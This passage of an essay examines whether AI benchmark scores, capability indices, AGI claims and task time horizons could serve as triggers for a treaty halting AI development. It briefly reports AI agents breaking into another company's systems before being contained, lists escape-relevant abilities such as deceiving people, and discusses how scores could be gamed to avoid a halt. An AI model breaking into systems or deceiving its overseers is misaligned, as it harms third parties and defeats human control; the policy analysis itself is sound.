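More recent benchmarks find the same unevenness in AI that works alone. *Remote Labor Index* (Mazeika, Gatti and colleagues, 2025) tests AI agents on a selection of 240 projects that freelancers had completed, in 23 categories of work including architecture, animation and data analysis. The professionals spent an average of 28.9 hours on each project, though half the projects took under 11.5 hours. An agent receives the client's brief and files and produces its own version. Human evaluators compare it with the professional's and decide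 whether a reasonable client would accept it. The automation rate is the percentage of projects on which the AI's work is at least as good as the professional's.

The best agent scored 2.5 per cent when the index came out in October 2025. By July 2026 Anthropic's Fable 5 had reached 15.8 per cent, ahead of Opus 4.8 at 8.3 and GPT-5.5 at 6.3, according to the Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation*. Part of this gain came from better test conditions. *What do “economic value” benchmarks tell us?* (Brand and Burnham, 2026) points out that the first agents had an hour per project and little of the relevant software. In July each agent had up to 24 hours, more than 30 professional programs and a second agent that criticised its drafts.

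How hard a project seems to people is a poor guide to whether AI models can complete it. The Center for AI Safety found that models were no less successful on projects that take professionals longer. Models still fail at transcribing music, which is quick for a skilled person, but they finish some coding and digital art projects in minutes when a person would need hours. When the leaderboard opened, successes clustered in audio work, image generation, report writing and data retrieval, according to Scale Labs' *Remote Labor Index (RLI)*. Nearly half of the failures involved amateurish quality, and over a third involved missing or unfinished parts.

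AI systems look much more capable on OpenAI's GDPval. *GDPval* (Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues, 2025) uses tasks written by professionals with an average of 14 years' experience, covering 44 occupations in the nine largest sectors of the American economy. Experts compare the AI's work with a professional's. By February 2026, according to Brand and Burnham, GPT-5.2 Pro matched or beat the professional on 74 per cent of tasks.

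| Benchmark | Work tested | Average human time | Best score found |
|---|---|---|---|
| Remote Labor Index | 240 freelance projects, mostly with visual output | 29 hours | 15.8% (Fable 5, July 2026) |
| GDPval | 1,320 tasks, mostly research and writing | 7 hours | 74% (GPT-5.2 Pro, February 2026) |
| APEX-Agents | 480 tasks in banking, consulting and law | 2 hours | 30% (Opus 4.6, February 2026) |
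| Agents' Last Exam v1.1 | 122 professional tasks in 55 sub-industries | Not stated | 45.9% (Gemini 4 Carbon, undated) |

GPT-5.2 scored 71 per cent on GDPval at its highest setting and 2.5 per cent on the Remote Labor Index at a medium setting. The difference in settings can't plausibly explain a gap that large. Both benchmarks are lists of valuable work, but if "most" means more than half the tasks, GPT-5.2 met the threshold on GDPval and was far below it on the Remote Labor Index.

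Neither list consists of whole jobs. Brand and Burnham note that both benchmarks give the AI all the information it needs in a single prompt, while workers have to find out what a client wants, ask questions and take feedback. They conclude that even near-perfect scores would not mean AI could replace these workers.

Newer models remain uneven. GPT-6 Astra passed 42.6 per cent of tasks on Snorkel AI's *Agents' Last Exam v1.1*, which tests long professional workflows. In September Artificial Analysis (2026), a company that benchmarks AI models, reported that Astra scored 6 points higher than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, on the company's overall index and tied for first place. But Astra scored about 45 Elo points lower than Sol on the company's own version of GDPval. Elo ratings are computed from head-to-head comparisons, and by the usual formula a 45-point gap means that the older model would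 win about 56 out of 100. A reader who saw only the overall index would miss this small loss.

### Same scores, different verdicts

A made-up example shows how much the aggregation rule matters. Testers score two systems in programming, mathematics, science, writing and visual design, with each score a percentile among skilled adults in that field. System A scores 99.9, 99, 99, 60 and 20, and System B scores 85 in all five.

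| Rule for halting | System A | System B |
|---|---|---|
| Majority: more than half the domains above the 90th percentile | Halt (3 of 5) | Continue (0 of 5) |
| Mean: average percentile of at least 80 | Continue (75.6) | Halt (85) |
| Minimum: every domain at the 80th percentile or higher | Continue (lowest is 20) | Halt (lowest is 85) |
| Majority, with programming, mathematics and science merged | Continue (1 of 3) | Continue (0 of 3) |

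All of these rules are reasonable readings of "better than people across most domains", but the majority rule stops only A, while the mean and minimum rules stop only B. A committee could reverse the majority rule's result for A by counting programming, mathematics and science as one domain, technical reasoning. A would then be above the 90th percentile in one domain out of three, and its developer could carry on with the same system. Merging the domains would also lower A's mean from 75.6 to 59.8. Regrouping could not affect B, because its scores are the same in every domain, so rival developers would have reason to argue about the list of domains only when a system's abilities were uneven.

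The unit of measurement matters too. Percentiles understate differences at the top of the scale, where moving from the best in a hundred to the best in a thousand adds only 0.9 to a score. Suppose ability in each field follows a bell curve, and testers instead record how many standard deviations a system is above the average skilled adult. A's scores become 3.09, 2.33, 2.33, 0.25 and −0.84. A now has the higher mean, 1.43 to B's 1.04, so a threshold of 1.2 would stop A and let B continue. *Vote'n'Rank* (2022), which proposes voting methods for ranking AI systems, makes the related criticism that averaging treats measurements from different tasks as if they were the same kind.

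The best rule depends on what people fear. The minimum rule suits someone who worries about AI that can replace people everywhere, because it triggers only when no weakness is left. Developers can easily evade it by neglecting one ability, as they can a 90 per cent threshold on the cognitive battery by Hendrycks and colleagues. A rule that halted development as soon as a system beat everyone in any single domain would be hard to evade, but it would have stopped AI research when Deep Blue won at chess. The majority rule falls between these two, and a developer can avoid triggering it by holding half the domains just below the 90th percentile. A rule based on the mean, which the Hendrycks battery uses, lets strengths make up for some weaknesses.

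### Arrow's theorem

Economists have studied a similar problem in elections, where a voting rule has to turn many people's preferences into one result. Gordienko, Jansen and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Arrow*, apply this work to AI benchmarks by treating each measurement as a voter and each model as a candidate. In 1950 the economist Kenneth Arrow proved that, with at least two voters and three candidates, no rule based on the voters' rankings can satisfy all of these conditions:

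- *Universal domain:* the rule works for any possible combination of rankings.
- *Social ordering:* it produces a complete ranking that doesn't contradict itself.
- *Weak Pareto:* if every voter prefers X to Y, so does the final ranking.
- *Independence of irrelevant alternatives:* whether X finishes above Y depends only on how voters compare X with Y, whatever they think of Z.
- *Non-dictatorship:* no single voter always decides the result.

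Gordienko and colleagues found violations of these conditions in real test results. They compared three models on a logic test by accuracy, speed and length of answer, and counted one model as better than another if it won on at least two of the three measures. GPT-4 beat Qwen1.5 on accuracy and length. Qwen1.5 beat GPT-3.5 on accuracy and speed. But GPT-3.5 beat GPT-4 on speed and length, so the comparisons formed a cycle and no model was best. The researchers found such cycles in 51 of the 57 subjects of the MMLU benchmark.

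Averaging each model's ranks avoids cycles but breaks the independence condition. In one subject, Claude 3 Opus ranked above GPT-3.5 until the researchers added Llama 2 to the comparison. Llama 2 was the least accurate model but was faster than Claude 3 Opus, so Claude dropped a place on speed and its average rank fell below GPT-3.5's. Such flips occurred in 44 of the 57 subjects.

Arrow's theorem does not make a halt unworkable, because a trigger needs only a yes or no about one system, not a ranking of many. The mean, minimum and majority rules in the example each give a definite answer for any set of scores, because percentiles against a fixed group of people contain more information than the bare rankings in Arrow's proof.

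The theorem matters more if the trigger compares systems with each other, as the 2023 open letter did when it asked for a pause on anything "more powerful than GPT-4". If the parties judged power by average rank, a developer's model could move above GPT-4 because an unrelated company released a weak model. Defining "smarter than" as "better in most domains" creates a similar problem. A system could beat Ann in two domains out of three, Ann could beat Ben in two, and Ben could beat the system in two. By that definition, the system would be smarter than Ann, Ann smarter than Ben, and Ben smarter than the system.

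Gordienko and colleagues argue that the theorem need not apply to benchmarks whose results follow a regular pattern, because the rule then doesn't have to handle every possible combination of rankings. One such pattern is *single-peakedness*, in which the models can be arranged along a line so that each measurement ranks one model highest and the others lower the further they are from it in either direction. Majority comparisons of pairs then never produce a cycle. In 1,426 of the 3,486 combinations of models and measurements the researchers tried, the rankings were single-peaked in every subject.

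These figures probably exaggerate the problem for a halt, because accuracy conflicts with speed and brevity, while different tests of ability tend to agree. When the tests agree closely, the choice of rule matters little because nearly every rule ranks the models in the same order. In a jagged profile the tests disagree, so the choice can matter more. *Partial Rankings of Optimizers* (2024), on comparing optimisation algorithms, cites an earlier warning that the choice of consensus method is "crucial and at the same time highly subjective".

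### How the Epoch Capabilities Index works

A statistician can avoid choosing among such rules by assuming that one underlying ability produces all the scores and estimating that ability. The Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) does this with 41 benchmarks, according to Epoch AI. Its method is similar to item response theory, which psychologists use to estimate test-takers' ability and the difficulty of the questions together.

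Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, describe the calculation. They predict a model's score on a benchmark with the formula

score = σ(α × (C − D))

Here C is the model's capability, D is the benchmark's difficulty, and α is how sharply scores rise with capability. The function σ(x) = 1 / (1 + e^(−x)) turns any number into a score between 0 and 100 per cent. A model whose capability equals the benchmark's difficulty scores 50 per cent.

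Suppose a benchmark has a difficulty (D) of 2.0 and an α of 3. Ho and colleagues estimate GPT-4's capability (C) at 1.60, so its predicted score is σ(3 × −0.40), or about 23 per cent. They put GPT-5 at 2.65, which gives σ(3 × 0.65), or about 88 per cent. In practice they start with the real scores, and a computer tries different values of C, D and α until the predicted scores are as close as possible to them.

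This method can compare models that were never tested on the same benchmark. If an old model and a newer one were both tested on an easy benchmark, and the newer one and the latest model were both tested on a hard benchmark, the newer model's scores link the other two. In the 2025 paper, Ho and colleagues had 1,324 scores for 179 models on 38 benchmarks, about a fifth of the possible model-benchmark pairs.

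The resulting scale has no natural zero or unit, because adding the same amount to every capability and difficulty leaves the predictions unchanged. Epoch AI therefore uses two models to fix the scale. It sets Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150, according to *Frontier Lag* (2026), an audit of how academic papers describe AI capabilities. A halt at 170 would begin when a model scored as far above GPT-5 as GPT-5 scores above Claude 3.5 Sonnet.

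That threshold is exact but not tied to human ability. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (2026) points out that Epoch AI does not link the index to a quantity that has meaning outside it, which lets the index combine many benchmarks but makes it harder to interpret. Epoch AI publishes curves that convert an index value back into expected scores on each benchmark, so negotiators could at least see how a model at 170 would probably score on existing tests.

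### What a single number hides

The formula gives each model only one capability. Ho and colleagues write that a single number can't really capture what a model can do, and that they chose it for simplicity. The index still predicts well on average, explaining about 81 per cent of the variation on benchmarks with more than 40 scores. But Claude models do better than predicted on SWE-bench Verified, a programming benchmark, and worse on GeoBench, which tests understanding of images, while Google's Gemini models do better than predicted on GeoBench. Ho and colleagues take this as weak evidence that developers train for different strengths.

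System A's score would therefore depend on which benchmarks the index contained. *Frontier Lag* groups the ECI's benchmarks into coding, mathematics, agentic work, knowledge and writing. A is outstanding at programming, mathematics and science, so it would probably rank above B on the ECI, and its poor visual design would have little effect on its score. If the index contained mostly design projects, B would rank higher.

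The estimates are also least certain near the top of the scale, where a halt would apply. Few models do well on the newest and hardest benchmarks, and Ho and colleagues think their method therefore overestimates how difficult those benchmarks are. As later models take them, the estimated difficulty may change, which would also change the index values of models already on the list. A treaty would need to freeze one version of the index or say what happens when a revision moves a model across the threshold.

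A single capability score is harder to defend when people are placed on the same scale as models. Most people solve the puzzles in the ARC-AGI benchmark almost perfectly but do little better than chance on GPQA's graduate-level science questions, and many models show the opposite pattern. *A Four Axis Bayesian Epoch Capabilities Index* (2026), from the General-Purpose AI Policy Lab, notes that no single index can rank people above these models on one benchmark and below them on the other. It uses four capabilities instead: scientific knowledge and reasoning, fluid intelligence (solving abstract puzzles), agentic ability (carrying out long tasks), and performance on older question-answering tests.

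On scientific knowledge, the best models in August 2026 were ahead of every group of people in the data, including committees of experts. On abstract puzzles, they had probably passed the average person but were still behind experts. On long tasks, they were reaching the level of a skilled generalist. These results are shaky because the researchers had scores for only 6 per cent of the combinations of test-taker and benchmark, and had to make assumptions, such as that experts are at least as good as average people at everything. In four of the ten computer runs, the models were instead still below the average person at puzzles.

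### Dangerous in a few domains

A system with uneven abilities might become dangerous long before it was better than people in most domains. GPT-6 Astra failed more than half of the professional tasks in Agents' Last Exam. OpenAI also tested it without its usual safeguards on ExploitBench, which measures whether a model can turn known software flaws into working attacks. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* reports a score of 100 per cent, compared with 78.5 per cent for GPT-5.6 Sol. On ExploitGym, a similar test, Astra succeeded 42.4 per cent of the time. OpenAI was concerned that Astra might have seen the old flaws during training, so it also built a test from recent ones.

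Under a majority rule, cybersecurity and biology each count as one domain among many, so a perfect score in either brings a system no closer to the threshold than a perfect score in translation. On the biology section of WMDP, a test of hazardous knowledge, the best model in the four-axis data scored 87.5 per cent, compared with 60.5 per cent for human experts. When OpenAI's agents broke into another company's systems in July 2026, the best agent on the Remote Labor Index still failed five projects out of six.

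People who favour a broad line can reply that a system's weaknesses limit what it can do with its strengths. An attack usually takes many steps, and all of them have to work. If an AI has a 95 per cent chance of succeeding at each of ten steps, it completes the whole attack about 60 per cent of the time. If its chance at one of those steps is only 20 per cent, its overall success rate falls to about 13 per cent. A jagged system would then be much less dangerous than its best scores suggest. Knowledge tests in particular may give false alarms, since the models' lead in science, according to the four-axis study, comes more from breadth of recall than from skill at research.

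This reply is stronger for some dangers than for others. A person who is good at the step the AI does badly can take it over, which brings the chance of success back to about 60 per cent. Software attacks are also easy to repeat. With a 13 per cent chance each time, twenty independent attempts would give about a 93 per cent chance of at least one success, if nobody noticed the failures. Someone trying to make a pathogen would have to buy materials and spend time on each attempt, and might be caught, so a weak step would be a much better safeguard.

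Supporters of a broad line could also answer that the majority rule is meant for loss of control, and that hazard-specific triggers should cover known hazards such as cyberattacks and biological weapons. They could argue that an AI would need many abilities to escape human control permanently, including planning, earning money, deceiving people and keeping its own computers running. The July break-in doesn't refute this argument, because OpenAI discovered and contained the agents.

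How much warning a broad threshold gives depends on whether abilities improve together. In *Crashing Waves vs. Rising Tides*, Mertens, Kuzee and colleagues (2026) distinguish surges of ability in small sets of tasks from steady improvement across many, and are testing for both on more than 3,000 tasks from the labour market. If improvement is mostly steady and widespread, a developer could set the threshold well below "most domains" and expect to reach it before any one ability became extreme. If abilities surge a few at a time, a system could gain a dangerous skill between tests while its count of domains above the 90th percentile rose by only one.

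## Has AGI already arrived, and what does the dispute show?

Well-known people have been announcing the arrival of AGI since 2023, while others deny that the same systems qualify. Negotiators who can't agree on what "most domains" means therefore can't count on everyone recognising AGI once it exists.

### Claims from researchers

In *Artificial General Intelligence Is Already Here*, published in October 2023, Blaise Agüera y Arcas of Google and Peter Norvig of Stanford University argued that chatbots such as ChatGPT were already AGI because of their breadth. The models could handle almost any topic, many kinds of task, several kinds of input and dozens of languages, and they could learn a new task from a description or a few examples in the prompt. Agüera y Arcas and Norvig compared them to ENIAC, which was built in 1945 and counts as the first general-purpose electronic computer even though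 it was slow and unreliable. They argued that invented citations and bad arithmetic did not disqualify the models, since a system without any flaws would be a superintelligence.

The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus replied to Agüera y Arcas and Norvig's essay within about a week. His *Reports of the birth of AGI are greatly exaggerated* (2023) placed it in a long line of premature announcements, including a belief from the 1960s that researchers could solve computer vision in one summer. Morris and colleagues at DeepMind objected to the models' unreliable answers. Agüera y Arcas and Norvig had expected resistance and offered four explanations for it, of which only the first is about evidence: doubts about the tests, loyalty to rival theories, a wish to keep humans special, and worry about the economy. They also wrote that general intelligence should be a "multidimensional scorecard, not a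 single yes/no proposition". That view is sensible, but it doesn't help anyone who needs a yes-or-no answer.

Early in 2026 four academics at the University of California San Diego made a similar claim in the journal *Nature*. They were Eddy Keming Chen, Mikhail Belkin, Leon Bergen and David Danks, whose fields range from philosophy to computer science. Johnson summarises their argument for the university. General intelligence requires ability in many domains and strong performance within them, and they sort the evidence for it into three tiers:

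1. Basic literacy and adequate conversation, roughly what the Turing test checks.
2. Gold-medal results in olympiads, doctoral-level problem solving in several fields, and competent creative and practical reasoning.
3. Revolutionary scientific discoveries, which very few people ever make.

They judged that leading models had reached the first two and that nobody should require the third. They argued that a machine can have general intelligence without being perfect or good at everything, since no person is, and without having a body or autonomy. In Chen's summary, "insofar as individual humans possess general intelligence, current LLMs [large language models] do too."

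This argument depends heavily on the comparison group. A system can match one ordinary person's range without reaching DeepMind's Competent level, which requires matching skilled adults at most tasks. The blog post *Turing cycles* (2026) criticizes the four academics for moving from "general intelligence" to "AGI" as though the terms meant the same thing. The terms do carry different expectations, because people who fear or invest in AGI usually mean a system that can do most human work.

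Their first tier now has experimental support. According to Johnson, another group at the university reported in March 2025 that judges in a Turing test took OpenAI's GPT-4.5 for the human 73 per cent of the time, much more often than they chose the actual humans. Since a machine can't be more human than people are, the result suggests that the judges relied on cues, such as a relaxed tone, that have little to do with ability, and that the test was a poor measure of intelligence by the time a machine passed it.

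### Claims from executives

Jensen Huang, chief executive of the chipmaker Nvidia, said in March 2026 that "we've achieved AGI". He was answering the podcaster Lex Fridman, who had proposed an unusual definition of AGI as an AI that could start a technology company and grow it until it was worth $1 billion. According to Fortune (2026), Huang qualified his answer by adding, "You said a billion, and you didn't say forever." The definition is specific, but an AI could meet it with a lucky product, without having very broad abilities.

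OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra on 3 September 2026. Greg Brockman told reporters that he personally believed OpenAI had reached AGI, and he ended the briefing with "Welcome to the AGI era" (Fried, 2026, *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts*). He left users to decide whether Astra qualified. Days earlier, according to press reports, Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, had complained that nobody had defined AGI well and dismissed the word as marketing language with little relevance.

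OpenAI did not formally claim in its launch materials that GPT-6 Astra was AGI. Business Standard's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra revives AGI debate as autonomy, cyber skills improve* compares Astra with the definition of AGI in OpenAI's charter. Astra had moved towards the autonomy the charter requires, but scored only 41.4 per cent on AutomationBench, a test of automating multi-step work.

On 6 September Huang wrote on X that AGI had arrived. By Fortune's count it was his third such declaration, and this time he did not mention the $1 billion company (Roytburg, 2026, *AGI is here, Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang has declared*). TechRadar's *Jensen Huang once again declares that ‘AGI has arrived’* notes that he had recently dismissed the term as effectively meaningless and that his post promoted Nvidia's chips.

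### Grounds for denial

Marcus objected first that Huang had given "no evidence and no definitions", and accused him of attempting "a takeover of a scientific question by corporate fiat", as quoted in Business Today's *Nvidia's Jensen Huang declares 'AGI has arrived'* (2026). AGI Society's *Evaluating Recent Claims of AGI* (2026) likewise found that neither Huang nor Brockman had named a definition, a test or a threshold. Researchers have proposed many tests for AGI over the decades, but none is generally accepted.

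Other critics thought the available tests were too narrow. The computer scientist Toby Walsh told Information Age (2026) that the most cited result, from the puzzle benchmark ARC-AGI-3, measured fluid intelligence and efficient adaptation, and that the "general" in AGI probably means no single test will ever be enough. Rebecca Johnson went further in the same article, saying she did not believe Astra was AGI, because no definition was stable enough to judge it by. Strictly, that is a reason to withhold judgment either way.

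The economist Basil Halperin based his view partly on having asked GPT-5.6, Astra's predecessor, to move his playlists from iTunes to Spotify. It succeeded, but only after he had sat "babysitting it for three hours". He also proposed a test that doesn't depend on company announcements. If investors expected AI to raise economic growth sharply, real interest rates (rates after inflation) should rise by roughly one percentage point for each extra point of growth. Astra barely moved them. Halperin also cited research by Isaiah Andrews and Maryam Farboodi of MIT, who found that long-term Treasury yields had fallen by more than a tenth of a percentage point, on average, around major model releases.

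Bond prices have the advantage that investors lose money when they are wrong. But the prices reflect expected growth, which depends on how fast businesses adopt AI as well as on what it can do. They would also make a poor trigger, because investors who expected a halt would expect less growth, weakening the signal as AI approached the threshold.

### One model, two scores

Much of the September dispute concerned the benchmark ARC-AGI-3. Its maker, the nonprofit ARC Prize, defines AGI as the ability to acquire any skill a human can, as efficiently as a human can. In the benchmark, a system plays two-dimensional puzzle games without instructions, so it has to explore, infer the rules and the goal, and plan its moves. Its score depends on how many actions it needs compared with people. To set the human baseline, ARC Prize tested about 500 members of the public and took, for each level, the median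 number of actions among the players who completed it.

Models did very badly on ARC-AGI-3 at first. ARC Prize's *Analyzing GPT-5.5 & Opus 4.7 with ARC-AGI-3* gives scores of 0.43 per cent for OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and 0.18 per cent for Anthropic's Opus 4.7. OpenAI's next model, GPT-5.6 Sol, scored 7.8 per cent, which puzzled the company because the same model had beaten commercial video games.

OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) attributed Sol's low score to the test harness. ARC Prize's standard harness discarded the model's private reasoning after every action. Sol could see its past moves and some brief notes, but had to work out the game afresh each turn. Once the record exceeded 175,000 characters, the harness also deleted the oldest part. OpenAI's engineers kept the reasoning and replaced deletion with compaction, which summarises older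 material. Sol's score on the public set of games rose from 13.3 to 38.3 per cent.

When Astra came out, ARC Prize tested it both ways and published the results on the same day. The Provider Adapter is a harness that uses OpenAI's own features for preserving reasoning and compacting long conversations. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* gives scores for six settings of how much the model reasons before it acts:

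| Reasoning setting | Standard harness | Provider Adapter |
|---|---|---|
| Maximum | 62.7% | 98.6% |
| Extra high | 59.3% | 98.4% |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% |
| Medium | 38.6% | 98.4% |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% |
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% |

If rivals had agreed to halt when a model scored 90 per cent, the same model, Astra, would have crossed the threshold at every setting with the adapter and at none with the standard harness. If they had chosen 50 per cent, Astra would have crossed it with the standard harness at the three highest settings but not at the three lowest.

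The better harness was also cheaper. Astra's best run cost about $19,000 with the adapter and $26,000 without it. On the tests it solved with both harnesses, Astra used 49 per cent fewer tokens with the adapter.

ARC Prize defends its standard harness as a common, minimal interface for comparing models from different companies, and believes that a future AGI should be able to solve the games under those conditions. OpenAI replies that its settings are the ones its customers use. ARC Prize has the better argument for ranking companies, but a halt should depend on the highest performance anyone can get from a model, which here means the adapter score. Even that may be too low, since someone may build a better harness later. Nvidia built one that took Claude Opus 5 from 30.2 per cent to clearing every level, according to TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model*. A model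 could therefore cross a halt threshold months after its developer finished training it.

News coverage exaggerated the gap between the generations by comparing Astra's 99.9 per cent with Sol's 7.8, scores from different harnesses. TNW admits it repeated this comparison. On the standard harness, Astra scored 62.7 per cent and Sol 7.8, which is still a very large jump for a single generation.

The human standard is ambiguous too. ARC Prize states that people can solve 100 per cent of the games, while OpenAI estimates from the published gameplay logs that the average human tester scored 48 per cent on the public set. Both claims can be true if people could solve every game but few solved them all efficiently. Astra's 62.7 per cent would then be well short of human performance by the first standard and better than the average tester by the second, although that comparison is loose because Astra's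 score comes from a different set of games.

OpenAI's launch post quotes ARC Prize's president, Greg Kamradt, as saying that Astra was "effectively reaching human parity on the benchmark". With the adapter, Astra needed fewer actions than the human baseline on 96 per cent of levels. ARC Prize nonetheless wrote that "we are not claiming that it is AGI". It had warned at the benchmark's launch that a perfect score would not prove AGI. ARC Prize points out that the benchmark's games have fixed rules and definite goals, unlike most of the world.

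### Moving the goalposts

People on each side accuse the other of changing the standard. Tests tend to lose their standing once a machine passes them. Hardly anyone now treats the Turing test as decisive, and ARC Prize is already on its third benchmark. It had expected people to remain more efficient than AI even after AI could finish its games, but Astra's results proved it wrong. Its next tests may look at whether AI can improve itself or produce open-ended innovations, which most people can't do on demand either.

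Replacing a test is often justified, because a system can pass it without having the broader ability it is meant to measure. Agüera y Arcas and Norvig accept this, writing that a test should be amended when it turns out to be insufficient. But sceptics can always call for another amendment, so no result ever obliges them to concede that AGI has arrived.

Forrester accuses Marcus of this. Marcus contributed to the cognitive battery by Hendrycks and colleagues, then answered Huang with a different list of ten tasks, several of which Forrester considers closer to superintelligence. One is writing an Oscar-worthy screenplay, which very few well-educated adults could do. But Marcus did not invent the list in response to Astra. He and Miles Brundage, a former OpenAI researcher, agreed on the tasks for a bet at the end of 2024, before the battery existed. The battery does not support Huang either,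 since Astra does not appear to have been scored on it.

Executives have moved the standard in the other direction. Huang accepted a definition in March and ignored it in September. Brockman wrote that the AGI era was beginning "whether you view it as this model, the last one, or the next one", a claim that no test of any particular model could refute. He did not argue that Astra met the standard in his own company's charter. Chen and colleagues loosened the standard more openly, giving reasons for each requirement they dropped, so readers can dispute a particular step.

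### Criteria written in advance

The bet between Gary Marcus and Miles Brundage shows how people can prevent this. Under the terms in *Where will AI be at the end of 2027?*, Brundage wins if a panel judges that AI systems can do eight of the ten tasks by the end of 2027. If Brundage wins, Marcus gives $2,000 to a charity Brundage picks, and if Brundage loses, he gives $20,000 to one Marcus picks. At those stakes, Brundage needs about a 91 per cent chance of winning to break even. In an early copy of *Who will win the bet between Gary Marcus and Miles Brundage*, from the forecasting website Metaculus, 54 forecasters gave him a 17 per cent chance.

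The two men fixed the tasks beforehand, so neither can now choose a test to suit Astra's results. This also makes the argument narrower and more useful, because anyone who disputes Marcus's count of one or two completed tasks out of ten has to say which others Astra can do. But Marcus has a stake in that count, and the bet leaves the ruling to the judges. They will have to decide what counts as an Oscar-calibre screenplay and whether a system may use a harness built for a single task.

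A set of criteria for "weak AGI" linked to Metaculus illustrates another limit. Blockchain.News' *Weak AGI Criteria Debate* (2026), a brief secondhand summary of a discussion on X, lists four: passing a form of Turing test, working out what pronouns refer to, doing well on the SAT, and playing a 1984 Atari game competently. By March 2026, participants were saying that GPT-4.5 had met the first, GPT-3 the second and GPT-4 the third, which left only the game. If that account is right, the written criteria had narrowed a vague dispute to one item that anyone could check.

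But three different models supplied the three passes, and the criteria would have to specify whether one system must do everything. The AGI Society raises the same point about OpenAI, which disclosed a proposed solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous problem about fluid flow, within days of the Astra claims. A more capable internal model had produced the proof, so it was not evidence about Astra, though it indicated that the public was arguing about a model that was no longer OpenAI's strongest.

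Written criteria also become outdated. If GPT-3 really could pass the pronoun test, then the test never measured the understanding its designers cared about, but the pass would still count under the criteria. A stable verdict is useful for settling a bet, but parties to a halt also need the verdict to reflect how dangerous a system is.

### From AGI to superintelligence

By November the dispute had moved from AGI to superintelligence. On 20 November 2026 Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, announced that he and the company's model Claude had proved the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about the distribution of prime numbers. Two days later Elon Musk wrote on X that undeniable superintelligence had arrived. He named no model and offered no evidence in the post, according to El Cronista's *Elon Musk, Tesla and SpaceX chief, on AI* (2026).

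Yann LeCun, formerly Meta's chief AI scientist, answered that AI still could not match an eight-year-old at physical tasks or drive a car in all conditions, which most 17-year-olds learn to do in about 20 hours. Other users replied that driverless taxis already carried passengers and that a 17-year-old has had 17 years of training, as NDTV's *AI's Mathematical Feat Sparks Superintelligence Debate Between Elon Musk, AI 'Godfather'* (2026) reported.

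The proof seems to be in fairly good standing. Andrew Sutherland of MIT had completed a series of independent technical checks by 27 November, and all the main ones succeeded, though the Clay Mathematics Institute had not yet recognised the problem as solved, according to Inc. Russia. Musk and LeCun could agree on every fact and still disagree about AGI, because Musk was judging by one outstanding achievement and LeCun by how much AI still couldn't do. Most proposed bans cover "cognitive tasks", and it isn't clear whether driving is one. It takes little strength or dexterity, and the hard part is perceiving the road and deciding what to do.

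Inc. Russia also reports that Shane Legg of DeepMind raised his estimate of the chance of AGI by 2028 from 50 to 65 per cent during the same weeks. He evidently thought AGI had not yet arrived, while Musk was announcing the stage after it.

### When the verdict would stop someone's work

Saying that AGI has arrived has so far had no downside for the speaker. Nvidia sells more chips if customers believe it, and OpenAI sells more subscriptions. If the same announcement obliged OpenAI to stop training, Brockman would have a strong incentive to find that Astra fell short. He could accurately cite the 62.7 per cent figure, ARC Prize's belief that an AGI should succeed on the standard harness, its refusal to call Astra AGI, and Walsh's view that no single test is enough. A competitor with a weaker model could just as accurately cite the 99.9 per cent figure, the human baseline and Brockman's own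 words from September.

Opposed interests would also affect which scores get measured. OpenAI's engineers investigated Sol's low score because it puzzled them, and found two settings that raised it from 13.3 to 38.3 per cent. If a high score could have triggered a halt, the company would have welcomed the low one, and nobody inside it would have had much reason to look for a higher one. Rivals would have a reason to look, but they could build a harness only for models they had access to, so they could not test a developer's unreleased models.

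Routine variation in test results could also decide whether a laboratory near the threshold had to stop training. TNW reports that Fortune compared saved copies of OpenAI's launch post and found that the company had changed five results after publication. Astra's rate of false answers went from 4.2 per cent to 2 per cent and back. OpenAI said most evaluations vary by a few points depending on the version of the model, the software around it and the particular run, which may well be true. Vincent Sunn Chen of the data company Snorkel AI said such changes were routine just before a launch.

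Parties to a halt could remove some of these openings by settling the details before anyone knows the scores. They would need to name the test and the set of questions, state whether the standard is the average person or the best, and count the highest score that any party gets with any harness. They would also need access to each other's unreleased models and a schedule for replacing tests on which models score close to the maximum.

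The agreement would not need to mention AGI. ARC Prize published both of Astra's scores but declined to conclude that the model was AGI, and the agreement could likewise separate the measurement from its interpretation. A developer could then accept that its model had reached the agreed score, and stop development, while still insisting that the model was not AGI.

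## Can the length of task an AI agent completes serve as the trigger?

A halt agreement that avoids the term AGI still needs a measurable trigger, and one candidate is an AI agent's *time horizon*, the length of task, in skilled-human working time, that it completes at a stated success rate. METR, the nonprofit that evaluates frontier models, introduced the measure in March 2025. Its chart of rising horizons soon became so well known that OpenAI and Anthropic competed to outdo each other on it, according to The Indian Express' *How do you measure an AI boom?*. The parties could agree to stop when a model reached a time horizon of a working week or a working month.

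### How METR measures a time horizon

*Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (Kwa, West and colleagues, 2025) describes the original method, which uses 170 tasks, nearly all in software engineering, machine learning or cybersecurity. The easiest, such as picking the shell script out of four file names, take a person a few seconds. A 56-minute task is to work out from examples how to convert data from one format to another and write a program that does it. An eight-hour task is to make a program for testing share-trading strategies run 30 times faster.

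The measurement then has four steps:

1. METR pays skilled people, with about five years' relevant experience on average, to attempt the tasks as fast as they can. It takes the geometric mean of the successful attempts, so if one person needs an hour and another four hours, the task counts as two hours long.
2. Testers put the model into a harness and run it on each task several times, eight in the 2025 paper and six now. They mark each run as a success or a failure. If a task has a graded score, the pass mark is a level that people reached.
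3. They fit an S-shaped (logistic) curve that relates the agent's chance of success to the logarithm of the human time.
4. They read off the length at which the curve crosses 50 per cent, or 80 per cent for a stricter measure.

The curve in step 3 has the formula

p = σ(β × (log h − log t))

Here p is the agent's chance of success, t is the time the task takes a human, h is the agent's 50 per cent time horizon, and β is how sharply success falls as tasks get longer. The function σ is the one in the formula for the Epoch Capabilities Index, and h and β are the values that best fit the results. When a task is as long as the horizon, the bracket is zero and the chance of success is 50 per cent. With natural logarithms, an agent with a two-hour horizon and a β of 0.86 would succeed on 80 per cent of 24-minute tasks and 23 per cent of eight-hour tasks.

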